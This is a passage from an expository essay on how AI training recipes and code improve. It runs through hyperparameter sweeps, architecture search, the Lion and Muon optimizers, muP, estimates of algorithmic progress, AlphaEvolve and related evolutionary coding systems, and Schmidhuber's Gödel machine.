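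Sweeps do badly when settings work only in combination. If a tenth of one setting's values are good, 60 random runs will almost certainly include one of them. If two settings both have to be in their best tenth, the chance that at least one run succeeds falls to 45%, and with three settings it falls to 6%. A full grid tests every combination of the chosen values, but five settings with four values each need 1,024 runs.

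Developers often change one setting at a time and stop when no single change helps. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) includes a sweep of this kind for a model with 130 million weights. Thirteen of the runs each changed one of five settings. None of them beat the starting recipe's loss of 3.296, though eight came within 0.005 of it. The worst run, which lowered the learning rate over 20% of training instead of 80%, ended at 3.334. Results like these show that none of those single changes improves the recipe. They don't rule out a better recipe that differs in two settings at once, which is the kind of improvement Yudkowsky expected blind search to miss.

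### Letting a program choose the architecture

Between about 2016 and 2020, many researchers tried to automate the design of the network itself. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network, the controller, to write descriptions of others. Each description specified details such as the size of the filters in each layer and which earlier layers fed into it. A program trained each described network to classify small photographs, then used that network's accuracy on other photographs as the reward for training the controller. After the program had trained 12,800 networks, on up to 800 chips at a time, the best design had an error rate of 3.65%, close to that of the best human designs.

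Esteban Real and colleagues at Google replaced the controller with evolution. They kept a population of 100 networks. In each round, their program picked 25 at random, copied the most accurate with one random change, trained the copy, and discarded the oldest network. This is very nearly blind search, and it worked at least as well as the controller. According to a 2019 survey by Thomas Elsken, Jan Hendrik Metzen and Frank Hutter, evolution and the controller both reached error rates of about 3.5% in Real's comparison, while choosing architectures purely at random reached about 4%.

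The small gap between evolution and random choice suggests that the networks' performance came mostly from decisions people made before the search began. They had already decided to build the network from repeated modules, how to stack those modules, and which operations the modules could contain. The search only determined the wiring inside the modules. Because the operations came from successful human designs, few of the possible networks were very bad.

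Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested this in 2019, using a set of designs that other researchers had created for DARTS, a method that picks components by gradient descent. Random search, with a shortcut that let candidates share trained weights, had an average error rate of 2.85% on the photographs, against 2.76% for DARTS. On a language task it did very slightly better than DARTS. A year later, Antoine Yang, Pedro Esperança and Fabio Carlucci trained more than 200 random designs from the same set, and nearly all of them scored within about a percentage point of one another. Changes to the training procedure mattered more than the choice of design.

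These searches show that people can describe a family of architectures in which almost any member is good, not that random changes can invent a good architecture. Lenat did roughly the same for EURISKO's heuristics when he divided them into small slots.

The search that produced the Lion optimizer was less constrained. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square, and uses the second to adjust the size of each step. In 2023 Xiangning Chen and colleagues, mostly at Google, searched among short programs built from common mathematical operations. Starting from AdamW, their search program inserted, deleted or altered lines at random and tested the results on small training tasks. It also tested the most promising candidates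 on larger tasks, because many programs that did well on small tasks did poorly on larger ones.

The winning program contained lines that did nothing useful. Chen and colleagues removed these by hand and were left with a very simple rule, Lion. It averages recent gradients and moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of the average to choose the direction. It stores only one average per weight. Chen and colleagues reported large compute savings on some image tasks and results similar to or better than AdamW's on language. An almost blind search had produced a short, useful rule, and other researchers only later gave a mathematical account of what it does. Still, the search started from an optimizer that people had designed, and people had already studied updates that use only the sign of the gradient.

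### Improvements that outran their explanations

People can also find a good change for a bad reason. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy at Google introduced batch normalization, which rescales the signals entering a layer to have an average of zero and a standard spread over each batch of training examples. They reasoned that each layer has to keep adapting as the layers before it change, and that steadier inputs would help. With batch normalization, their image classifier reached the same accuracy as before in one-fourteenth of the training steps.

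Batch normalization was meant to speed up training by reducing shifts in the distribution of each layer's inputs. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology added random noise after the normalization, so that the distribution shifted at every step. The network still trained faster than one without normalization. They also found that normalization didn't reliably reduce the shifts, and proposed that it works by making the slope of the loss change more gradually, so that training can safely take larger steps. So batch normalization was a deliberate redesign that worked even though the reasoning behind it was probably wrong.

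In 2020, Noam Shazeer at Google found that gated layers improved a model, but he wrote that he had no explanation and credited the success to "divine benevolence". An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by weights and passes the results through a simple curve. A gated layer calculates two sets of results and multiplies them together, so one set controls how much of the other gets through. Shazeer made the gated layers narrower to keep the number of weights the same, and a version called SwiGLU lowered the loss from about 1.68 to 1.64. Most large open language models now use gated layers. Gundlach and colleagues later found that, in a small model, SwiGLU reduces the computing needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 1.17.

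### Two changes with a theory behind them

Maximal update parametrization, or muP, is the clearest example of theory replacing search. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI developed it because the best learning rate for a small network is usually wrong for a large one, and sweeping learning rates on the largest models is too expensive.

A unit in the network adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. AdamW changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. Each change has the sign that pushes the unit's output the right way, so their effects add up. With *n* inputs of about size 1, one step changes the output by about *n* times the learning rate. A learning rate of 0.004 therefore changes the output by about 1 in a layer 256 units wide, but by about 33 in a layer 8,192 units wide, which would wreck the training. Dividing the rate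 by 32, to 0.000125, brings the change in the wider layer back to about 1.

muP applies similar reasoning to each type of layer and to the size of the random starting weights, which need a different correction because their contributions mostly do cancel. Developers can then tune a narrow network and transfer the settings to a wide one. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The result beat published figures for a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning cost 7% as much as the training. The theory strictly describes networks of unlimited width, and it doesn't by itself say what to do about depth or the length of training. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) therefore combines it with a sweep that tries a narrower range of settings each time the width doubles. Theory supplies the starting point, and the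 search corrects its errors.

The Muon optimizer, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in late 2024, came from both theory and experiment. It treats a layer's weights as a matrix that turns a list of inputs into a list of outputs. A typical gradient would change the layer's response strongly along a few input directions and hardly at all along the rest. Muon keeps these directions but makes the change equally strong along all of them.

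A small calculation shows why this could help. Suppose the slope of the loss is 10 along one direction and 0.1 along each of 999 others, and to be safe no direction may change by more than 1. Shrinking the ordinary gradient step to fit this limit changes the strong direction by 1 and each of the others by 0.01, for a predicted fall in the loss of about 11. Changing all of them by 1 gives a predicted fall of about 110. Equal changes are the best choice under that limit, as long as the slopes remain accurate. In a real network, slopes change during a step and noise may dominate the weak directions. Jordan's group tested whether the idea worked in practice by using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

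Muon's gains shrank when others tested it against a well-tuned AdamW. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* found that Muon needed 10 to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* carefully tuned AdamW and ten alternatives, many of which were claimed to train 1.4 to 2 times as fast. The best were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 130 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. Much of the advantage claimed earlier had come from comparing a tuned new optimizer with a poorly tuned AdamW.

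Uneven tuning can also make a new method look worse than it is. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) used Muon on image models with learning rates that earlier researchers had chosen for AdamW, so it treats its results as a lower bound.

The decline with size may not be permanent. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) modified Muon with a method called Hyperball, which keeps the overall size of each weight matrix fixed. At 1.2 billion weights, this raised the speedup over AdamW from about 10% to between 20 and 30%, and the advantage grew with longer training. Hyperball runs start out slightly worse and pull ahead only as the learning rate falls, so a developer who judged them halfway would have rejected the change. A run with eight billion weights also ended with a lower loss than AdamW, though people had picked the settings for both by hand.

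### Dividing up the progress

Recipes have improved a great deal overall. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, all of which imply that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. It's much harder to say which changes were responsible.

Gundlach and colleagues measured changes one at a time in a network with 3.6 million weights. They reported each result as a compute-equivalent gain, which is 10 if the old recipe needs ten times as much computing as the new one to reach the same loss.

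| Change to a small language model | Gain by itself |
|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each block of layers instead of after | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| A newer way (rotary encoding) of marking the order of tokens | 1.44 |
| Gated layers (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

They also switched from an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language work before 2017, to a transformer, the kind nearly all language models use today. An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a transformer uses attention to look back at earlier tokens directly. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total of 21.7, but the actual total was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would do worse than it did in a Model T. The components of a recipe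 come to fit one another, so removing one does extra damage, and combining the results of such tests exaggerates what each component contributed. This is a mild form of the interdependence that Yudkowsky expected in minds.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) used published results from hundreds of models to estimate a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, far more than the 7.9-fold total. Gundlach and colleagues think most of the difference comes from changes that matter more at larger scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, and the part of the loss that training can remove fell faster for the transformer. It was proportional to compute to the power −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its efficiency advantage over the LSTM by about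 2.4.

The second such change corrected advice from 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most additional compute to train larger networks. Under their formula, a network trained with a hundred times as much compute should have 29 times as many weights but only 3.5 times as much training text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about tenfold, and they named the resulting model Chinchilla. The earlier advice was wrong partly because it was based on models that were too small.

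When the results are extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the switch to transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the correction to Kaplan's advice 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold. The product is about 3,360, and the first two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. But the extrapolation covers models with tens of thousands of times the compute of the largest ones in the experiment. Even with the curves fixed to their measured values at small scale, changing the difference between the exponents by a quarter in either direction would move the total to 485 or 35,860. An older network with better settings might also narrow the gap. Ho and colleagues had allowed for changes in exponents and judged their effect negligible, though they fitted a model to scattered historical results rather than running controlled comparisons. The experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of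 how large it was in 2023.

Neither total is very informative about training text. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), combined seven model recipes with seven collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on the combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text produced a gain of 12.0 over the period, compared with 3.7 from better model recipes. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had argued for the same ranking, but noted that new architectures and Muon had begun to contribute more.

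Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, because the sum of a recipe score and a text score explains 88% of the variation in their results. But their yearly rates suggest otherwise. If the separate improvements of 12.0 and 3.7 times were independent, they would multiply to a joint improvement of about 44 times over six years, whereas the reported joint rate of 1.57 times a year compounds to only about 15. This shortfall is almost the same as the one Gundlach and colleagues found among components of the network.

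Patel and Han also think their comparison undervalues work on models, which mainly made much larger training runs possible. Many changes to normalization and starting weights save little computing but prevent a long run from failing. Small networks may also benefit more from carefully chosen text, since they have less capacity for anything else. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing a few assumptions could shift some estimates of the overall rate by nearly a factor of ten. Patel and Han cite another estimate by Ho and colleagues, a gain of 3 times a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64.

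### Hanson's thousands of small insights

These figures bear on a disagreement from the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. In a chapter of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson discussed Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart hoped that his team would use its tools to build better tools, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community as well as a few important ones. He summarized Yudkowsky as expecting hard, mathematical thinking to lead to deep insights and much better architectures. Hanson doubted that people would soon find an architecture that made so much difference.

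The transformer appeared nine years later. If Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, this one change of architecture produced most of the gain in efficiency up to 2023, which favours Yudkowsky. The change can also make progress look steadier than it was, because the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with the amount of computing used. Researchers who compare each year's models with an LSTM will see that advantage grow as companies spend more on computing, even if nobody has discovered anything since.

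The transformer's designers at Google wanted a translation system that could process a whole sentence at once on parallel chips. They didn't start from a theory of intelligence, and they built the system largely from existing parts, including attention. It could count as one insight or several, depending on whether those earlier inventions are included. The progress in training text looks more like Hanson's account, since it came from a long series of better filters that researchers could simply try out. In the same debate, Hanson had some sympathy for Lenat's view that architecture is overrated and that AI systems mostly lack knowledge. Patel and Han's result fits that view reasonably well, although nobody typed the knowledge in by hand as Lenat had planned.

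Measurements of efficiency also leave out much of what Hanson was talking about. He claimed that a few key insights aren't enough to make a tool effective. A component that keeps a month-long run from collapsing but saves no computing adds nothing to these totals, even though there may be no model without it. Hugging Face recommends starting from an existing design because thousands of experiments at many organisations have gone into the standard transformer and its optimizers. Although Yudkowsky was closer to right about where the largest measured gains would come from, Hanson was closer to right about what it takes to turn them into a working system.

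### How the recipe-makers improve

In terms of the five questions, the improver here is a community of researchers running experiments, and they change nearly everything except the individual weights. Candidate changes come from earlier recipes, calculations like the one behind muP, hunches and, in architecture search, random edits within limits that people set. Most are accepted or rejected based on measurements on small models. How well researchers understand the changes varies: with muP, a calculation predicts the right setting in advance, while Shazeer didn't claim to understand why gated layers work.

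Most gains help with later improvements only by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If Muon cuts the tokens in every test by a tenth, the same compute budget allows about 11% more tests, but the researchers are no better at choosing them. muP helps somewhat more, because researchers can use it to identify experiments on large models that they can skip. Even so, the people proposing the changes remain much the same, so this is weak self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense.

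## AlphaEvolve: a language model proposes, a test selects

The search that produced the Lion optimizer edited programs at random and kept those that trained small networks best. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, runs a similar search but has a language model write the edits. It has improved several parts of Google's AI computing, including the training of AlphaEvolve's own language model. People still supply the test that determines which edits are kept. Recent comparisons suggest that this test and the way people pose the problem often matter more than the details of the search.

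### Two predecessors

In "Evolution through Large Models" (2022), Joel Lehman and colleagues at OpenAI replaced random edits with edits from a language model trained on changes that programmers had made to real code. "Hyper Algorithm Design Agent" (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) calls such models "intelligent mutation operators". In one test, Lehman's group put up to five bugs into a short program and required a single edit to repair them all. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs and reached zero at five, while the language model's fell about linearly. This is strong evidence that a language model can make several changes at once that help only in combination, at least in programs that resemble ones it has seen.

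DeepMind's FunSearch followed in 2023. It evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines, using millions of suggestions from a small language model. One problem was to find the largest set of points with no three in a line on a grid with three positions in each dimension. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the record of 496. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the newer system can edit hundreds of lines and usually needs only thousands of suggestions.

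### One turn of the cycle

A user gives AlphaEvolve a working program and marks the blocks that it may change. The starting version can be crude. The user also writes an evaluation function, which runs the program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats the same cycle:

1. It takes a program to edit, called the parent, from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration. The database keeps programs of many different kinds, so one early success doesn't take over the whole search.
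2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, instructions and any background the user has provided.
3. A language model replies with edits, each giving the exact lines to remove and the lines to put in their place. AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new program on small tests. If it does well enough, harder tests follow.
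5. The new program goes into the database with its scores.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a program that trains an image classifier. The parent program's classifier labels 86.2% of images correctly, and the program's overall score, which averages accuracy with a second measure, is 0.624. An older program in the prompt scores 0.513. The language model's output suggests that the parent's network is too small and may memorise its training images. The model doubles the number of layer blocks from three to six and replaces the Adam optimizer with AdamW, which also shrinks the network's weights slightly at every training step.

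AlphaEvolve would then train the new network. If it scored 0.65, it would be a good candidate to serve as a parent later. But nothing in the cycle checks the language model's explanation. If the extra blocks raised the score by 0.04 and AdamW lowered it by 0.01, AlphaEvolve would measure only the net gain of 0.03 and keep both changes. Yudkowsky had the same complaint about natural selection, which tests whole organisms.

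### Forty-eight multiplications

The ordinary way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method recursively to 4×4 matrices takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a procedure that takes 48 for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers.

AlphaEvolve did so by improving a program that searches for such procedures. Each procedure corresponds to a table of numbers, and the starting program used gradient descent to look for a good table. So AlphaEvolve searched for better programs, each of which searched for better tables. The evaluation rounded the numbers in each table to the nearest integer or half-integer, so that a table that was only approximately right wouldn't count as correct.

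The number of multiplications alone would have been a poor score because a program stuck at 49 would get no credit for any progress short of 48. The researchers also scored the share of random starts that reached a program's best result. A program that reached 49 from three starts out of ten could then beat one that reached it from only one, so the search could build on smaller improvements.

The successful line of programs took 15 rounds of edits, which added random noise, limits on large values and a penalty for numbers far from an integer or half-integer. The aim behind that penalty came from the researchers, who had asked for nearly whole numbers in the prompt, but the language model worked out how to pursue it in code. The number of settings the program tuned rose from 2 to 13. Each new setting needed a line of code that used it and an entry giving its range. Using a setting without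 giving its range would presumably crash the program, and an entry for an unused setting would do nothing. In the image-classifier example, the prompt includes an explicit instruction to make such paired changes together.

This was the first improvement in its setting for 56 years. Mathematicians already knew methods with fewer than 49 multiplications, but those methods don't work recursively on larger matrices. For complex matrices with 4,096 rows, the new procedure takes about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method after six levels of recursion. It has no practical advantage for real matrices, because each complex multiplication takes three real ones, and the saving wouldn't make up for that until the matrix had more than 10<sup>32</sup> rows.

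AlphaEvolve also matched the best known result on about 75% of more than 50 other mathematical problems and beat it on about 20%. The improvements were often tiny. In 11 dimensions, for example, it fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one, one more than the previous record.

### What Google gained

The gains in Google's own computing are easier to value, because Novikov and colleagues compare most of them with code already in use.

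| What AlphaEvolve changed | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres | The rule in production | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average |
| Rule for dividing up matrix multiplications in Gemini's training | A rule designed by experts | The routine runs 23% faster, and training takes 1% less time |
| Attention routine for a widely used transformer | Code from an optimizing compiler | 32% faster |
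| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's AI chip | An already highly optimized design | Removes unnecessary bits, which later design tools also caught |

The scheduling rule is short enough to work through by hand. If a job would use a fraction *c* of a machine's free processors and a fraction *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free, the job would take half of each, so the machine scores −3. On a machine with 5 processors and 64 gigabytes free, it would take 80% of the processors and 25% of the memory, for a score of −4.56. The scheduler picks the first machine. The second would be left with one processor and 48 gigabytes, a combination few jobs could use. Google tested the rule in a simulator on recent workloads that the search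 hadn't used, then confirmed the gain after introducing the rule everywhere.

The training result is the most direct case of an AI system speeding up its own development. But if "23% faster" means 1.23 times the speed, the routine originally took only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would save no more than that. AlphaEvolve also cut the time needed to optimize the routine from several months of engineering to days of automated experiments. This may matter more than the 1% saving, since engineers could repeat the process for other routines.

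The chip result had little value, because later tools would have found it anyway. A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) reported a more impressive circuit. Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, said the design was counterintuitive but so efficient that Google built it into the next generation of TPUs. According to the same report, AlphaEvolve also cut unnecessary writing in Spanner, Google's large database system, by 20%. These are company claims, and an unexpected circuit isn't necessarily much better than a conventional one.

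Novikov and colleagues call the gains for AlphaEvolve itself "moderate" and say the feedback takes months, because a faster routine helps only when Google trains another model. Google would need 69 successive savings of 1% to halve its training time, which would take about 17 years at one every three months. However, AlphaEvolve can work on many routines at once.

### Taking AlphaEvolve apart

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed on two tasks, searching for matrix procedures and packing spheres around a central one. In the version without evolution, the language model received the original program every time, so no edit could build on an earlier one. In another, the prompt contained no added background about the problem. Both changes made results significantly worse on both tasks.

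On the matrix task, a single small language model also did worse than the usual mixture of models. FunSearch had gained nothing from larger models, so AlphaEvolve seems to make better use of a capable model's suggestions. Results were also worse when the researchers allowed edits only to the loss function. This fits the idea that coordinated changes matter, because AlphaEvolve could no longer add a term to the loss function and change the matching setting elsewhere in the program. But the restriction would also have hurt results if the optimizer simply had room for improvement.

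These experiments show that AlphaEvolve's parts matter on two hard problems, but not that a simpler system would fail on most other problems. Researchers outside DeepMind have since tested whether it would.

### When simple sampling does as well

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. Repeated sampling means having a language model write many complete programs and keeping the best. Sampling in rounds also involves showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran, without favouring the better ones. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them, and sampling in rounds did so on six.

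| Problem (higher is better) | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sampling in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles in a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Points placed to avoid small triangles | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Spheres around a central one, 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

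The language models' training data ended before DeepMind published AlphaEvolve, so they hadn't memorised its answers. But ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each problem, so some of the small differences could be luck. Both plain methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems, where each method wrote 50 programs.

AlphaEvolve remains far ahead on the spheres. It had more background knowledge and probably a much larger budget, and the spheres are one of the two tasks where Novikov and colleagues found that evolution helped. Plausibly, building on earlier programs helps when a solution needs a long series of improvements, while a good language model can solve many of the other problems in a few attempts. Evolution shouldn't get all the credit, however, because ShinkaEvolve also uses it and scored 402 on the spheres, worse than sampling without any evolution.

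Other open systems have also come close to AlphaEvolve, so comparable results apparently don't require a secret search design. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. It also reports outperforming ShinkaEvolve and another open system, OpenEvolve, on six of nine under matched conditions.

Gideoni and colleagues found that the statement of the problem mattered more. For one inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers used their understanding of the mathematics to rewrite the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions and was easier to carry out. All three of their methods then reached 0.3482, a further gain roughly twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

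Expert advice in the prompt may also help. ShinkaEvolve reached the best known circle packing in all three runs with such advice, and in one of three runs with a minimal prompt. This is weak evidence, because even if the advice made no difference, four successes among six runs would be split this way one time in five.

### Do the edits show foresight?

A language model can write several changes that fit together, which Yudkowsky thought evolution could hardly ever do. It is less clear whether the model can predict that the result will be better.

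*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four open systems, with 100 rounds of search per run. The best program was typically only six edits away from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on programming-contest tasks, so most attempts did not lead to it.

Another language model sorted the edits into nine overlapping types. The most common type was changes to numerical settings. But the odds of raising the score were 1.6 times as high for edits that made a program more efficient and 1.55 times as high for edits that changed its structure. They were 3.6 times as high for edits that brought in an outside software library, but the sorting model did not identify this type reliably. The systems' language models would presumably propose more of the productive kinds if they could predict which edits would help, though good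 structural changes could also be rarer because they are harder to think of.

Much of the later work in a run was parameter tuning. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and tuned their numbers with Bayesian optimization, a standard method that uses the results so far to choose the next values to try. With only 24 tests per program, this matched or beat the run's final result in 13 of 15 cases. The language model had contributed a useful structure and then searched inefficiently for good parameter values. About 30% of the lines it added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier from the program's ancestors.

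Pelleriti and colleagues then went back to 36 points at which a run had found a new best program, and gave a language model the same prompt ten times. It almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the original's score. They conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible. This doesn't quite follow, because the parent program, which the model was asked to improve, may already have had more than 76% of that score, in which case the new program was worse than its parent. A better measure would be the share of the original's improvement over the parent that the new programs recovered.

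The language model therefore gives the search limited foresight. It has learned enough about code to identify which changes belong together, so the search can reach programs that require several changes at once, where random editing would get stuck. The model is much worse at predicting which coherent program will score best, so the systems test a great many.

### Where the score comes from

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, note that EURISKO had depended on its user to judge results and remove bad heuristics. AlphaEvolve doesn't need a person to do this in each cycle, but somebody has to write a program beforehand that judges the results. In its *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, Google Cloud therefore asks customers for working code and their own measures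 of success.

Writing a good evaluator can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out the unstated constraints and scoring needed to lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. For the published mathematical results, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems and advised on how to formulate them.

A search will also exploit whatever the evaluator fails to measure. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored contest programs on private tests that the search hadn't used. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points.

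Noise in the scores causes similar trouble. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to design scaffolds for answering competition maths questions, and scored each design on about a hundred answers. With so few answers, the search mostly picked designs that had scored well by chance. The winning scaffolds lost more than ten percentage points on new questions and did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

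Google therefore had people check some of the most important results. Automatic tests compared the new attention routine with the old one on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the new routine was correct for every possible input. Chip designers validated the circuit. Formal proofs could replace some of this checking where the requirement is exact. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) combines teams of AI agents with such proofs.

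Computing time is another limit. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate one program, which is plenty for a scheduling rule but not for most changes to a language model's training recipe. One of Hugging Face's small tests for SmolLM3 took 288 chip-hours. At that rate, testing a thousand candidates would take 288,000 chip-hours, slightly more than the final training run. Testing most of them on even smaller models would take less computing, but some of the changes chosen that way might not help at full size.

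### A faster routine, the same proposer

AlphaEvolve uses a language model, Gemini, to propose changes to code the user has marked. The model sees some of the earlier attempts, and AlphaEvolve uses scores to choose which programs to build on. It fits the third of Yudkowsky's epochs fairly well, because the AI does much of the labour but people make new kinds of improvement possible. It doesn't refute his prediction that a program without intelligence would remain a mere compiler, because Gemini could already write code when the search began.

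AlphaEvolve can find an improvement without anyone understanding why it works. The language model usually gives a reason for an edit, but AlphaEvolve would accept an edit that scores well even if the reason was bad. People can often work out afterwards why the resulting program succeeds, since it is ordinary code. Google chose AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule over one from reinforcement learning partly because engineers could read and debug it.

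AlphaEvolve's gains do reach the language model that proposes changes, but they make it cheaper to train without making its suggestions much better. If Google spent the 1% saving on extra training, the loss would fall from 2.04 to 2.0395 on the made-up scaling curve from earlier. A more capable language model improves AlphaEvolve, so Novikov and colleagues suggest training future models on what AlphaEvolve achieves. That would improve the proposals themselves, which is much closer to strong self-improvement than speeding up a matrix routine.

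## From the Gödel machine to the Darwin Gödel Machine: proof replaced by trial

AlphaEvolve can rewrite any code its user marks, but its own database and selection rules stay as DeepMind's engineers wrote them. A seed AI was supposed to work on its own program, and two designs with similar names do this. The Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change is useful, and nobody has built a useful one. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change first, then tests the result. It has become much better at coding, though its edits achieved very little when they weren't selected by score.

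### A rewrite that needs a proof

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

One part of the program deals with the outside world, perhaps by steering a robot, and collects rewards. Another part searches for proofs. It starts from axioms, formal statements that describe the hardware, the program's own code, the ways the environment might behave, and the goal. The goal is typically to maximise utility, the expected total of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life:

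u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here, s is the entire contents of the machine's memory, Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward at each moment, and T is the last moment of the machine's lifetime.

The proof searcher also writes candidate replacements for the current program. A single bit of memory, the switchbit, controls whether a candidate runs. The machine sets it to 1 only after proving, for some time t<sub>1</sub> in the near future, that

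u[s(t<sub>1</sub>) ⊕ (switchbit = 1), Env(t<sub>1</sub>)] > u[s(t<sub>1</sub>) ⊕ (switchbit = 0), Env(t<sub>1</sub>)]

The sign ⊕ means that only the switchbit differs between the two sides. Under the formula, running the new program must have a higher expected reward than continuing with the old one.

Carrying on includes searching for other rewrites, so a rewrite can fail the condition even if it improves on the current code. Suppose a machine has 100 days left and earns one point a day. It finds a rewrite that would earn two points a day, or 200 in total, but would delete the proof searcher. If the machine can prove that ten more days of searching will produce a rewrite earning three points a day, waiting is worth 10 + 270 = 280 points, and it won't switch. A version of the first rewrite that keeps the searcher is worth 20 + 270 = 290, so the machine accepts it. Schmidhuber concludes that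 every rewrite the machine accepts is the best available, given its axioms and its way of searching.

Proof has an advantage over testing here, because measuring how much reward a rewrite brings over the machine's whole lifetime would take that whole lifetime, leaving no time to test anything else. Still, in the 1990s Schmidhuber and his colleagues had already built working learners that relied on trial. These programs changed their own learning rules, checked from time to time whether reward had come in faster since each change, and undid the changes that failed this check.

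### Why nobody has built a useful one

The first obstacle is the search. The machine runs every possible proof-writing program, giving longer programs a smaller share of the time. Suppose the right program has 20 instructions, each chosen from 16 possible ones. Its share is one part in 16<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>24</sup>. At a billion steps a second, the search could take 38 million years for every step the right program needs. The method is still optimal in a technical sense, because this factor doesn't grow as the problems get harder. The machine can replace its searcher with a faster one, but it has to use the slow one to find the proof that justifies the replacement. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, classes the approach as brute force and considers it infeasible in practice.

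Finding suitable axioms is at least as hard, because the usefulness of most changes depends on the tasks the system will meet and on how its other parts will respond. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which may help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another. Nobody has axioms from which to prove how a network with billions of weights will respond to a new tool.

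Schmidhuber does give examples of easy proofs, such as one that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the moment it takes to install the faster version. But this is the sort of improvement an optimizing compiler makes, and changes that don't affect a program's behaviour are probably the easiest to prove useful.

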